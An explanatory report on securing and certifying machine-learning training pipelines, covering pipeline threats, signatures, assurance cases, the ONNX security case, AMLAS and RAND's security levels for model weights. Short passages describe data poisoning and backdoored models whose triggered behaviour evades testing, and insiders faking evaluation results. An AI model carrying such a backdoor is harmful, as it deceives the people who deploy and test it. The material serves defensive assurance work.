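# Measuring and certifying the security of machine-learning training pipelines and model releases

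## Training pipelines, attackers and the meaning of assurance

A machine-learning training pipeline consists of the steps a developer takes to turn data into a working model, and the software and machines that carry them out. Its main product is a set of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model or alter it without the developer's help. Securing a pipeline means protecting the weights, and everything that goes into making them, from people who want to copy, change or block them. To measure and certify that security, the developer has to find out how well the protection works and then convince customers and regulators who did not see it in operation.

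Security engineers classify harm to an asset by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the asset, integrity means that it is complete and unaltered, and availability means that authorised people can use it when they need it. All three properties apply to every artifact, which here means any file the pipeline consumes or produces, such as a dataset, a script or the final weights.

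A hypothetical developer downloads a public language model with 70 billion parameters, also called weights. At two bytes per parameter, the file is 140 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket drive. The developer fine-tunes the model, which means training it further, on its own set of ten million documents, a third of them scraped from the web. It then serves the result online and gives signed copies to two licensed customers.

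### From collection to update

The first stage is data collection, in which crawlers fetch web pages and the developer adds documents that it owns or has licensed. A thief at this stage gets the private part of the collection, such as customer records. An attacker can alter the public part without breaking in. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes attackers who post text on public pages and wait for a crawler to collect it. Changing training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants is called poisoning. Datasets made of links are also vulnerable because the page behind a link can change or vanish after someone has checked it. Even without an attack, a collection can contain material its makers don't know about. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) note in *The Grand Software Supply Chain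 of AI Systems* that the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples that developers had already used to train popular image generators.

Cleaning software then removes duplicates, filters out junk and repairs errors. It touches every document, so an attacker who compromises it can alter many at once. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of a compromised Python package that silently changes the data. Reviewers who correct or label documents can also copy them. A developer who loses the cleaned dataset may be unable to recreate it, because the web will have changed.

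During training, a cluster of processors works through the documents and adjusts the weights a little at each step. The code and settings also shape the outcome, so someone can change the model without touching the documents. In an example from the Coalition's guide, 80% of the training text comes from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Swapping the last two numbers would triple the amount of forum text used in training. An intruder on the cluster may find the data, code and weights in one place, and one who only wants to do damage can halt a run that costs a great deal per hour.

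Long training runs can crash, so the software periodically saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A checkpoint from late in the run is nearly as valuable to a thief as the finished model and is often less well protected. Attackers can also tamper with checkpoints. In a scenario from the same guide, an insider alters a recent checkpoint and forces a restart, so training resumes from the altered copy. Deleting checkpoints destroys all the work done since the last surviving one.

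Evaluation is the testing developers use to decide whether a model is fit to release. If the test questions leak, someone can prepare a model to pass. If nobody can reproduce the tests, an insider can report fraudulent results and get a malicious model released. An attacker who disables the test system puts the developer under pressure to release the model untested.

Finished weights may sit in storage for years, where the obvious danger is theft. The Coalition also warns that loose permissions or inadequate signing could let an insider change stored weights, and every application built on them would inherit the change. An extortionist could delete or encrypt the weights, leaving the developer with no model to serve.

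At release, the developer either distributes the weights or serves the model through a public interface. Some older file formats can run code on the machine that loads them, so a model file can carry ordinary malware. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred such models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Attackers can also threaten the availability of a served model. Providers meter use in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. In 2026, ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reported that five allied cyber agencies had warned of attackers who use up an organisation's token supply to lock out its users, or who run up its bill with queries that make a model process its own output repeatedly.

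Developers repeat the whole process each time they update a model. They often add user logs to the next training set, which gives the public another way to tamper with it. Customers of an online service also face the risk that the provider will replace the model without changing its name and leave them no earlier version to return to.

### Suppliers and attackers

Much of this happens outside the developer's organisation. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on the AI supply chain in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026, jointly with agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance divides the supply chain into six parts: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. The invented developer depends on outsiders for all six. Strangers wrote a third of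 its documents, another organisation trained its starting model, and it very likely rents its processors.

Software is probably the part that outsiders underestimate most. Cesarano and Monperrus built a reference system from 48 open-source projects in production use. Those projects have 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 packages when indirect dependencies are included, and roughly 392 million lines of code, far more than any developer will read. No particular company runs exactly this system, so the figures give only a sense of scale.

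For most parts of the chain, the agencies list key questions that a buyer can ask a vendor, such as how it ensures that nobody has tampered with its training data. The questions are sensible, but the buyer receives only the vendor's answers, and the agencies caution that the effectiveness of the security tools now on sale "can be hard to verify".

A threat model is a written statement of who might attack, by what means and to what end, which a developer draws up before choosing defences. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, listed motives in a paper of about 2022: stealing the training data, stealing intellectual property, embarrassing the owner, causing economic damage, and disrupting critical functions that a model manages. Attackers' means vary even more widely. One attacker can only publish a web page, another is an employee with a password to the checkpoint store,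 and a third works for an intelligence service. A defence that stops the web publisher may do nothing about the employee. Graded scales of attackers exist because their means vary so widely.

### Digests and signatures

Digests and digital signatures appear throughout what follows. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 32-byte digest whether the file is a one-line note or 140 gigabytes of weights, and changing any byte of the file yields a digest that looks unrelated to the old one. A customer can compute the digest of the file they received and compare it with the one the developer published. This helps only if the published digest came by a route the attacker does not control, since somebody who can swap a file on a server can usually swap the digest beside it. A digital signature solves this problem. The developer keeps one key secret,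 publishes another that matches it, and uses the secret key to compute a signature over the digest. Anyone with the public key can check that signature, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one.

A valid signature ties an exact file to the holder of a key, but it doesn't show whether the file was sound when it was signed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that such checks verify data only against its source and miss any change made before publication. Cesarano and Monperrus similarly note that the digest of a model checkpoint authenticates the file but carries no information about the process that produced it. Early in 2026, attackers got into the release process of LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to language models, and published a version that stole cloud credentials. Valid signatures offer no protection when the legitimate build system produces the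 malicious release, as it did here. Provenance, a signed record of how an artifact was produced, is an attempt to cover the steps before signing.

### Security, assurance and compliance

Assurance concerns what somebody is entitled to believe about a pipeline's security. *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines assurance as the grounds for justified confidence that a claim "has been or will be achieved". The invented developer might guard its weights very well and still be unable to prove it to anyone. Its customers, who see a file and a signature, have far less assurance than its engineers, who see the logs, although the pipeline is equally secure for both.

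NIST's online glossary lists several competing definitions of assurance. An older one defines it as a measure of confidence that a system's features and procedures enforce the security policy, which presupposes that the policy is a good one. The newer wording ties assurance to a stated claim, and a note adds that assurance is typically relative to a specific set of claims. Under that definition, "this pipeline has high assurance" is incomplete unless it specifies the claims. NIST's related entry, *System Assurance*, requires the confidence to cover weaknesses introduced deliberately or by accident at any point in the life cycle. A trained model's life cycle begins with the first document collected, so an inspection of only the final file comes late in that cycle.

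Compliance means meeting the terms of a rule or standard. Suppose a rule requires two people to approve every change to the training code, and an auditor finds two names beside every change. The developer complies, but an insider can still alter the model if the second person approves without reading or if an administrator can edit checkpoints directly. A NIST handbook calls compliance a form of "veneer security" and ranks demonstrations of it among the weakest approaches to assurance, below testing and analysis, which rank below structured argument from evidence. The label is a little harsh, and the handbook also gives compliance "an important informing role". Showing that a developer follows a good rule is still evidence of security, provided somebody has also considered whether the rule works.

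That last question belongs to validation, which engineers distinguish from verification. In NIST's terms, verification confirms that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation confirms that it is right for its intended use. Suppose the invented developer specifies a filter that drops every document from a list of known malicious websites. Verification means checking that no document from those sites got through. Validation means checking whether dropping them protects the model, which it may well not, because a poisoner can use a site that nobody has listed.

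The line between security and safety is less settled. Security usually means protection against attackers, while safety means protection against harm to people, property or the environment, typically from accidents. NIST deliberately defines security more broadly, to align it with safety, and includes protection against faults and human errors. There is a case for that, since deleted weights are lost whether the deletion was an accident or an attack. The narrower sense is more useful for assurance, because accidents and attacks require different evidence. Engineers can estimate how often disks will fail from past failures, but attackers look for weaknesses that nobody tested. Safety and security can also conflict. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) observes that redundancy, a standard remedy against breakdowns, creates more work for security.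 For example, keeping three backup copies of the weights protects a developer against disk failure but also means there are three more copies to secure against theft.

Confusing safety with security can distort a review. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) discusses the Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both. Reviewers who use this one word for everything may check that a hazard analysis is thorough but never ask for a threat model or evidence that anyone verified the signatures.

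### Four questions about the invented developer

With these distinctions in hand, the invented case comes down to four questions that a customer or regulator would want answered:

1. Can somebody steal the weights?
2. Did anyone tamper with the training data?
3. Is the file that a customer received the one that the developer trained?
4. Does the model hide unwanted behaviour?

None of them concerns availability. Outages matter to paying customers, but they are easy to notice, whereas a model can keep working normally after it has been stolen or poisoned.

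The first three resemble attacks on ordinary software, where people also steal source code, corrupt the inputs to a build and swap downloads. The third is a little trickier for models because developers often store the weights at lower precision before serving them, to save memory. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that this produces a different file with different numerical behaviour under the same name. The online version of the invented model might therefore fail a digest comparison with the customers' copies even if nobody has tampered with it.

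The fourth question is a new kind of question. Cesarano and Monperrus separate symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and configuration files, from trained ones. A reviewer can work out what a symbolic artifact will do by reading its explicit logic, but inspection alone does not reveal the behaviour of a trained artifact, which lies in billions of learned numbers. If a programmer adds a secret password to a login program, some instruction accepts that password, and a patient reader can find it. A language model's weights contain no single instruction that plays that part. ODNI drew the same contrast when it wrote that in traditional software "all outcomes can be explained by the code".

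Malicious code in ordinary software does go unnoticed, and nobody reads 392 million lines, but reviewers could find it by reading more of the code with better tools. With weights, they have to rely mostly on testing, which, according to NIST, can show that errors are present but not that they are absent. This limit matters most for a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input, because a model with one can perform normally on every test that lacks the trigger. The Australian Cyber Security Centre expects methods for explaining a model's inner workings to make poisoned models easier to spot, but describes the field as still evolving.

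## Security claims and assurance cases

A developer who calls its pipeline secure has not yet made a testable claim. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, traces this to an asymmetry: one successful theft shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. The same asymmetry makes bad advice hard to refute. Refuting the claim "nobody is secure without this safeguard" would require finding a secure system that lacks the safeguard, and no observation can identify one. A list of mandatory safeguards can therefore grow for years without any evidence to justify removing an item. The claim "these safeguards are enough" is easier to test, because a single break-in despite the safeguards refutes it.

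Even then, people have to agree beforehand on what counts as a break-in. Suppose a bribed engineer copies the invented developer's weights. The developer can reply that it only ever meant protection against outsiders, and its customers have no text to hold against it. A testable security claim closes off that reply by naming the asset, the property, the attacker, the conditions and the period. For instance:

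> Until the end of 2027, nobody who starts without a staff account can copy the final weights from the storage cluster, as long as the cloud provider's administrators are honest.

The asset is the final weights in one cluster, so the checkpoints need a separate claim. The property is confidentiality. The claim assumes an attacker who starts without an account, so a thief who took the weights using a stolen password would refute it, but the bribed engineer, who already has an account, would not. A customer who worries about bribery can ask for a second claim that covers it. Months without a theft will not prove the claim, however many there are, but everyone now knows which events would refute it. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) treats this as normal for the field. It says that security claims should change in response to counterexamples, as the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos held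 that scientific theories and mathematical theorems do.

A missing attacker model can be enough to leave a security claim unsupported. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* audited 24 security claims from 12 studies of encryption schemes that derive their keys from biological data. It rated 14 claims unsupported and 10 partly supported, and a missing attacker model was a recurring reason. Several studies cited good scores on randomness tests as evidence of strength, but such tests show only that an output looks random, not that an attacker cannot reproduce it. These studies cover a small area of cryptography, and claims in other areas may well be better supported.

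### The parts of a case

An assurance case sets out the support for a claim so that other people can inspect it. The MITRE presentation *Building An Assurance Case And What Is Needed To Complete These Models* (2022) traces the form to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in 1958 described how people justify claims in practice. In Toulmin's account, a claim rests on grounds, which are particular facts, and a warrant, which is the general reason why facts of that kind support such a claim. If somebody questions the warrant, it needs its own backing. For example, a developer might claim that a downloaded model file is unaltered. The grounds are that the file's digest matches the published one. The warrant is that nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same digest, and the backing is cryptographers' long record of failed attempts to do so.

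Assurance cases use plainer names for similar concepts. The claim is the assertion to be established, which authors usually split into sub-claims. The evidence consists of documents such as test results and logs. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and the assumptions are whatever the argument relies on without justification.

*CoDefeater* (2024) defines a defeater as a doubt or objection that challenges a claim by pointing to a gap in the evidence or reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), distinguishes two kinds. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false, for example when the testers examined an earlier version of the model. A rebutting defeater is evidence that contradicts the claim, such as a customer's file with the wrong digest.

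Engineers often draw an assurance case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Two common notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). In GSN, claims are called "goals", arguments "strategies" and evidence "solutions". GSN also has separate elements for context, assumptions and justifications, and a small diamond marks a branch that still needs to be developed. CAE uses the names "claims", "arguments" and "evidence". MITRE maps both notations onto Toulmin's scheme and they match closely, so the choice between them matters much less than the quality of the reasoning.

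### From safety to security

Safety engineers established the assurance-case method. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) lists car making, rail signalling, nuclear power, defence, and oil and gas among the industries where standards or regulations require assurance cases. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends them to infusion pump manufacturers.

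Security cases can use the same structure, but their evidence can weaken even if nobody changes the system, because attackers can study a defence and look for a way round it. A crack in an aircraft wing, by contrast, grows at a rate that doesn't depend on what the inspector has published. *SoK* (2024) gives an example from seL4, the core of an operating system. Researchers proved mathematically that information could flow through the system's storage only where its security policy allowed. Five years later, other researchers discovered Spectre, a leak in the processor that violated the proven property. The proof had relied on an incomplete model of the processor.

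A security claim therefore needs an end date and a list of events that would reopen it, such as a new published attack, a leaked key or a change of model. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for security in machine learning* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly says a model that keeps learning needs a fresh security assessment whenever its developer produces a new version. Some engineers maintain "dynamic" assurance cases that change along with the system.

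Security cases also have less documented use. *Security Assurance Cases* (2020), a systematic review, found many suggested uses and several ways to build a case, but far too little validation. The thesis *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) reports that the researchers who propose an approach mostly build and validate the example cases themselves. It suggests that this may be because companies lack interest or because sensitive security data is hard to obtain.

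### A small case for the invented developer

The hypothetical developer wants to assure its two licensed customers that they "run exactly the weights we trained". A testable version of this claim is that, for twelve months after release, the weights each customer loads are byte-for-byte identical to the file the developer's training run wrote. The claim should hold even if an attacker controls the download server and the network between the companies, but it assumes the attacker has neither the developer's signing key nor administrator rights on the customers' machines. It does not cover the online service, where the developer may run a lower-precision version.

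The argument follows the file from the training cluster to the customer's processors. If the file stays the same at each step, it is the same at the end. That gives three sub-claims:

1. The file that the developer signed is the file that the training run wrote.
2. The file on each customer's disk is the file that the developer signed.
3. Each customer's server loads that file and no other.

For the first, the training software logs a digest of the final weights as it saves them, and the signing tool records the digest of the file it signs. The two digests match. For the second, each customer checks the signature and returns the result. For the third, the customers' loading software checks the signature at every start, rejects any file that fails, and logs the digest of each file it loads.

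A reviewer raises a defeater against the third sub-claim, that the check may exist without ever running. A similar failure occurred in a Jeep hack that MITRE describes. The attackers replaced the software on a controller that acted as a gateway inside the car. The software images carried a checksum, which is like a simple digest, but the car did not use it. The developer responds to the defeater by sending each customer a copy of the model with one byte altered. Both servers refuse to load it, and the developer adds the date, the software version and the result to the case. This closes the defeater until a customer changes its loading software.

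Specialists disagree about whether such an answer should increase confidence in the argument. Diemert and colleagues describe one view on which resolving a defeater only restores the confidence held before anyone raised the doubt, and another on which it should add some. The second view fits this example better, because testing the altered copy gave the developer a result it did not have before.

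The next defeater concerns the first sub-claim. An administrator of the training cluster could swap the final weights after the last training step but before the software computes the digest. The log and the signature would then both match the wrong file. The developer trusts both of its administrators but has no way to detect a swap. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) follows Assurance 2.0 in offering three ways to deal with a defeater: defeat it, mitigate it, or keep it as an acknowledged residual doubt. In that paper's example, incident monitoring is supposed to detect every novel cyberattack within a day. The paper assumes, for illustration, that the remaining doubt is minor because it concerns only the speed of detection.

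A swapped file would make the hypothetical developer's top claim false, so the developer cannot treat this defeater as minor. It could narrow the claim to exclude attackers with administrator rights on the cluster, which would be honest but would give customers less assurance. It decides instead to leave the defeater visibly open until it has an independent check on the training run. Even with the defeater closed, the claim would not cover poisoned training data.

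### The ONNX case

Some machine-learning software has a published security case. ONNX, the Open Neural Network Exchange, is an open format for moving models between tools, and ONNX (2026) publishes a security assurance case for the library that reads and checks files in this format. The project wrote the case to support its application for a good-practice badge from the Open Source Security Foundation. The case covers only one piece of software that a pipeline might use.

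ONNX's main claim in version 1.2, dated August 2026, is memory safety, meaning that a malicious model file should not be able to make the library read or write outside the memory meant for it. Attackers commonly use such access to take over a machine. The claim covers reading a file, validating it, converting it between versions, and working out the types and shapes of its data. The scope also includes the integrity of the packages ONNX publishes, and ONNX promises that a model cannot use file paths to reach outside its own directory.

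ONNX is just as specific about what it excludes. It does not promise protection against files that exhaust a machine's memory or processing time. It does not yet consider its reference implementation, which runs models, safe for production use on untrusted inputs. It also excludes attacks on a user's own machine and vulnerabilities in the upstream code of indirect dependencies. Resource exhaustion was the only one of the six threats listed in ONNX's February 2026 draft with a "high" likelihood. Users therefore have to guard against the most likely attack themselves, but the stated exclusion makes this clear to them.

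Other differences between the two versions are more worrying. According to the draft, validation ran by default whenever a user loaded a model, and the software rejected unknown fields in a file. Version 1.2 contains neither assurance. Loading a model does not run the checker, the software keeps unknown fields, and even a model that passes the checker may contain parts that violate the ONNX specification. ONNX gives no reason for the change. A developer who relied on the draft and skipped their own validation would have loaded unchecked models without knowing it.

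As evidence, ONNX cites tools that search the source code for flaws, test builds that detect memory errors as they occur, mandatory review of changes, signed releases, and two-factor login for maintainers. It has also begun fuzzing, which tests whether a program fails when given large numbers of malformed inputs. The draft listed fuzzing as "not yet", and version 1.2 lists it as "early stage", with the reference implementation still not covered. But ONNX mostly names its methods without giving results. For example, it doesn't report how long the fuzzing has run or what it has found. The case is closer to a well-organised inventory than to an argument, because it lists no defeaters and doesn't explain why this evidence is enough for these claims.

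### AMLAS and what security would change

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a more complete method for machine learning, though researchers at the University of York designed it for safety. The method has six stages. Each ends with an argument pattern, which is a GSN template that the developer fills in with its own evidence.

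The running example in AMLAS is a car that must notice pedestrians. In the first stage, engineers decide what the car needs from the learned component, such as identifying people at a crossing from 50 metres away. In the second, they turn this into measurable requirements, such as detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and placing a feature within five pixels of its true position. The third stage covers data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and the engineers log how they collected and processed it. In the fourth, they train candidate models, select one and record their decisions. In the fifth, the model is verified on data that its developers have never seen, because developers who know the test cases may fix only those cases and leave the general weakness in place. In the last stage, the engineers test the model inside the car and monitor whether their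 assumptions, such as daylight, still hold. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency-braking system for pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces.

AMLAS's order of work would suit a security case, but its starting point would not, because it admits security requirements only where they affect the safety of the model's output. A case built this way would leave out theft of the weights, since a pedestrian detector still works after its weights are stolen. A security version would have to begin with a threat model alongside the hazard analysis, and it would need claims about confidentiality at every stage where the data or weights exist.

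The data stage needs the most work. None of the four required properties concerns tampering, and one suggested accuracy check is for experts to inspect a subset of the samples. Inspecting a random subset works for common errors, but if an attacker plants 100 documents among the invented developer's ten million, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of containing any of them. The developer would also need evidence of where each document came from and whether it had changed since collection.

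Rare cases also need different treatment in a security case than in a safety case. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a road-sign classifier with 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. A dataset might lack a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. AMLAS lets the developer explain why such a gap is not a problem, and in a safety case rarity can be part of the explanation. Rarity is a weak reason to dismiss the gap in a security case, because an attacker can look for the missing combination and create it.

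AMLAS also relies on logs that engineers keep of their own work. An insider who altered the training data could alter the log to match, so a security case needs records that the people under scrutiny cannot edit. AMLAS focuses on supervised learning, particularly classification, where each input has a right answer. A language model that writes free text has no obvious equivalent of the five-pixel requirement.

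Work specific to AI security does not yet fill these gaps. *AI Security Assurance* (Shukla, Wen and Katt, 2025) proposes a framework that covers requirements, threats, testing and levels of assurance, but describes it as conceptual and leaves validation to future work. The NCSC states that its *Principles for the security of machine learning*, which are guidance for developers and operators, are not a comprehensive assurance framework.

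### Confirmation bias

The people who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed. Diemert and colleagues warn that these writers tend to favour arguments and evidence they already believe, and that this bias has contributed to severe accidents. The structure of a case may make the bias worse, because a tree of claims with evidence under every branch looks thorough even if nobody searched for contrary evidence.

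Defenders of the method reply that a good case requires such a search. Assurance 2.0 asks authors to consider how far their evidence would also support the opposite of the claim. Asking this about the invented developer quickly exposes the swapped-weights problem, because the log and the signature would match whether the administrators were honest or one of them had replaced the file before the software computed the digest.

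Practitioners use this approach. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, and the most common ways of gaining confidence were peer review, defeaters and comparison with checklists. The participants preferred these qualitative methods to numerical scores, but they also complained of extra work, poor guidance and subjective results. The researchers recruited the participants through their own professional networks, so the group may be more familiar with defeaters than most engineers.

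The search for defeaters is often haphazard. Gohar and Hunter (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, observe that it has no standard structure, and they sort defeaters into seven broad categories that a team could use as a starting point. *CoDefeater* tested language models as a source of new defeaters in two case studies. Adding defeaters does not necessarily add scrutiny, since authors can pad a case with weak objections that they know how to answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes recording the reason for including each defeater and, above all, for dismissing one, so that a reviewer can check that judgment later.

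An independent reviewer has less at stake in the answer but also knows less about the system. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes reviewers who must do "industrial archaeology" to find the argument and evidence in the documents, and authors who assume that reviewers know the system as well as its developers do. The open defeater depends on the fact that the invented developer's software computes the digest a few minutes after training ends, and an outsider might never learn this. Independent challenge therefore works only if the reviewer can question the engineers and see the logs.

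It is still uncertain whether searching for defeaters reduces bias. Interviews show what practitioners do, and a taxonomy or a trial with language models can help them find more objections, but none of these shows that teams who search for defeaters end up with fewer false claims. Testing that would require comparing cases written with and without the search and counting how many of their claims later failed.

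## Security levels

A security level is a grade of protection defined by the strongest attacker that a system should withstand. Every security claim has to specify an attacker, and a shared scale of levels makes claims easier to compare than when each developer describes attackers in its own words. A developer who says "we are at level 3" has specified only the attacker. It must also state which asset it protects, which property of that asset, and for how long.

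### RAND's scale of attackers

The best-known security scale for AI comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). The scale covers theft of the most capable models' weights but not tampering or outages. It therefore helps answer whether somebody can steal the invented developer's weights, but offers little on the other three questions about that developer.

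RAND first sorted attackers' operations into five grades of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money, infrastructure and access behind them. Each grade has all the abilities of the grades below it, and each has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions. The table condenses them and adds, for each level, one measure that RAND first lists at that level.

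| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Resources for one operation | A measure that first appears here |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stored only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and skill but real access | Approval by more than one person for sensitive access |
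| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years of work, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | Weights on a completely isolated network |

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers.

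OC3 is an awkward grade because it covers both a disgruntled researcher and a criminal syndicate. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment, and SL3 combines the measures needed against both. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. They range from guessing passwords and exploiting unpatched software to bribery, eavesdropping on electronic emissions and military takeover. RAND included most of them because they had been used in real attacks. It also included a few newer ones that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and some state techniques that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

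Experts estimated how feasible each vector was for each grade of attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. It showed them tentative scores, collected objections and held workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of single numbers. The published scores are therefore a rounded summary of opinion rather than calculated averages. For example, RAND (2024) said in its press release that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, and the most capable state more than 80%.

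A single score hides wide differences in expert opinion. Experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers, but disagreed about physical intrusion, supply chains, human spies and the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The SL2 benchmark therefore has much stronger expert agreement behind it than the SL5 benchmark.

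### From levels to lists of controls

RAND assigned each security measure to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the vector it blocks, counting a score above 1 as feasible. It then adjusted the lists with the experts, partly to add redundancy. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. RAND left much to the judgement of each security team, but an auditor comparing several developers needs more standardised controls.

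NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of numbered security controls, such as rules about who may log in or which code may run. MITRE notes that US federal agencies generally draw on it. To apply the catalogue to a particular kind of system, people can write an overlay, which lists only what to add or change. MITRE wrote guidance on applying the catalogue to AI before NIST had issued any. The US Department of Defense has its own guide to tailoring controls for AI systems, and NIST announced in 2025 that it would write AI overlays.

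RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) applies the catalogue to the third level. It adapts 262 controls to address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND expects a developer to be able to introduce the controls in stages over six to twelve months. The number of vectors is close to the 30 that remain after excluding the eight of 38 that experts in 2024 rated as probably out of reach for OC3.

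*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach at the top of the scale. It is a first draft, version 0.1, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker who matches RAND's OC5, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. Unlike RAND's 2024 scheme, it protects research secrets and covers integrity and availability as well as confidentiality.

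Its central design is an isolated network with even more isolated "weight enclaves" inside it. Each enclave sits in a single facility. Any system that needs direct access to the weights has to run inside an enclave and may run only code that the developer has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth should prevent theft of the weights even if the other defences fail. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. Current chips also fall short of the design. On NVIDIA's Blackwell processors, for example, memory isolation depends on the host computer's main processor.

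The draft concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare for, such as those for buildings and chips, so a developer could meet all of them and still be far from SL5. Thiergart and colleagues also acknowledge three large uncertainties: whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in incoming data, and whether a long-distance link between enclaves can withstand an attack by a state. The second would matter most to the invented developer, which scrapes a third of its documents from the web.

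In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet achievable. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers can now build SL5 facilities with proven technology, but only to run finished models, and only with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access.

The size of the weights matters too. RAND assumes that the most capable models take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent. The invented developer's 140 gigabytes would pass through the same bandwidth limit much sooner, so the limit would protect them less.

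### Levels for research secrets

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend RAND's scale to "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. They report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. These insights are harder to contain than weights, which are a file that a developer can lock in one place. Some insights fit in a few sentences, so a thief may only need to overhear a conversation.

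The report lists 44 attack vectors. Six are new, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder and drawing secrets out of people in conversation. The report defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, using the same five grades of attacker. The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2 this is an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with those who need it. At ISL5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the measures include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

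Twenty experts took part, and their views differed partly by background. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the cost, while most from intelligence considered them essential for defending against states.

One company can reasonably have different security levels for different assets. In an example from the report, a developer aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. A level for the weights is incomplete unless it covers every copy. The invented developer might protect its own copy to SL3, but each licensed customer also has a copy, and a thief can target the least protected one.

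### Strength, depth and coverage

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, uses the word "level" differently. Its seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, grade how deeply an evaluator checks a product against its stated security claims. At EAL1 the evaluator mainly tests whether the security functions work as described, while EAL7 requires a formal, mathematical treatment of the design. A higher level gives more reason to believe the claims, but the claims may be modest. The higher levels also require evaluators to attempt harder attacks, so they partly reflect the strength of the product's security.

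OWASP, a community that publishes free guidance on software security, has an AI Security Verification Standard with 191 requirements, each assigned to level 1, 2 or 3. OWASP describes the levels as the depth of assurance, but they classify the requirements, not how thoroughly each one is checked. A higher target level therefore mainly increases the number of requirements tested. One requirement is to verify that the login credentials of AI agents "rotate on a defined schedule", which could mean once a day or once every ten years.

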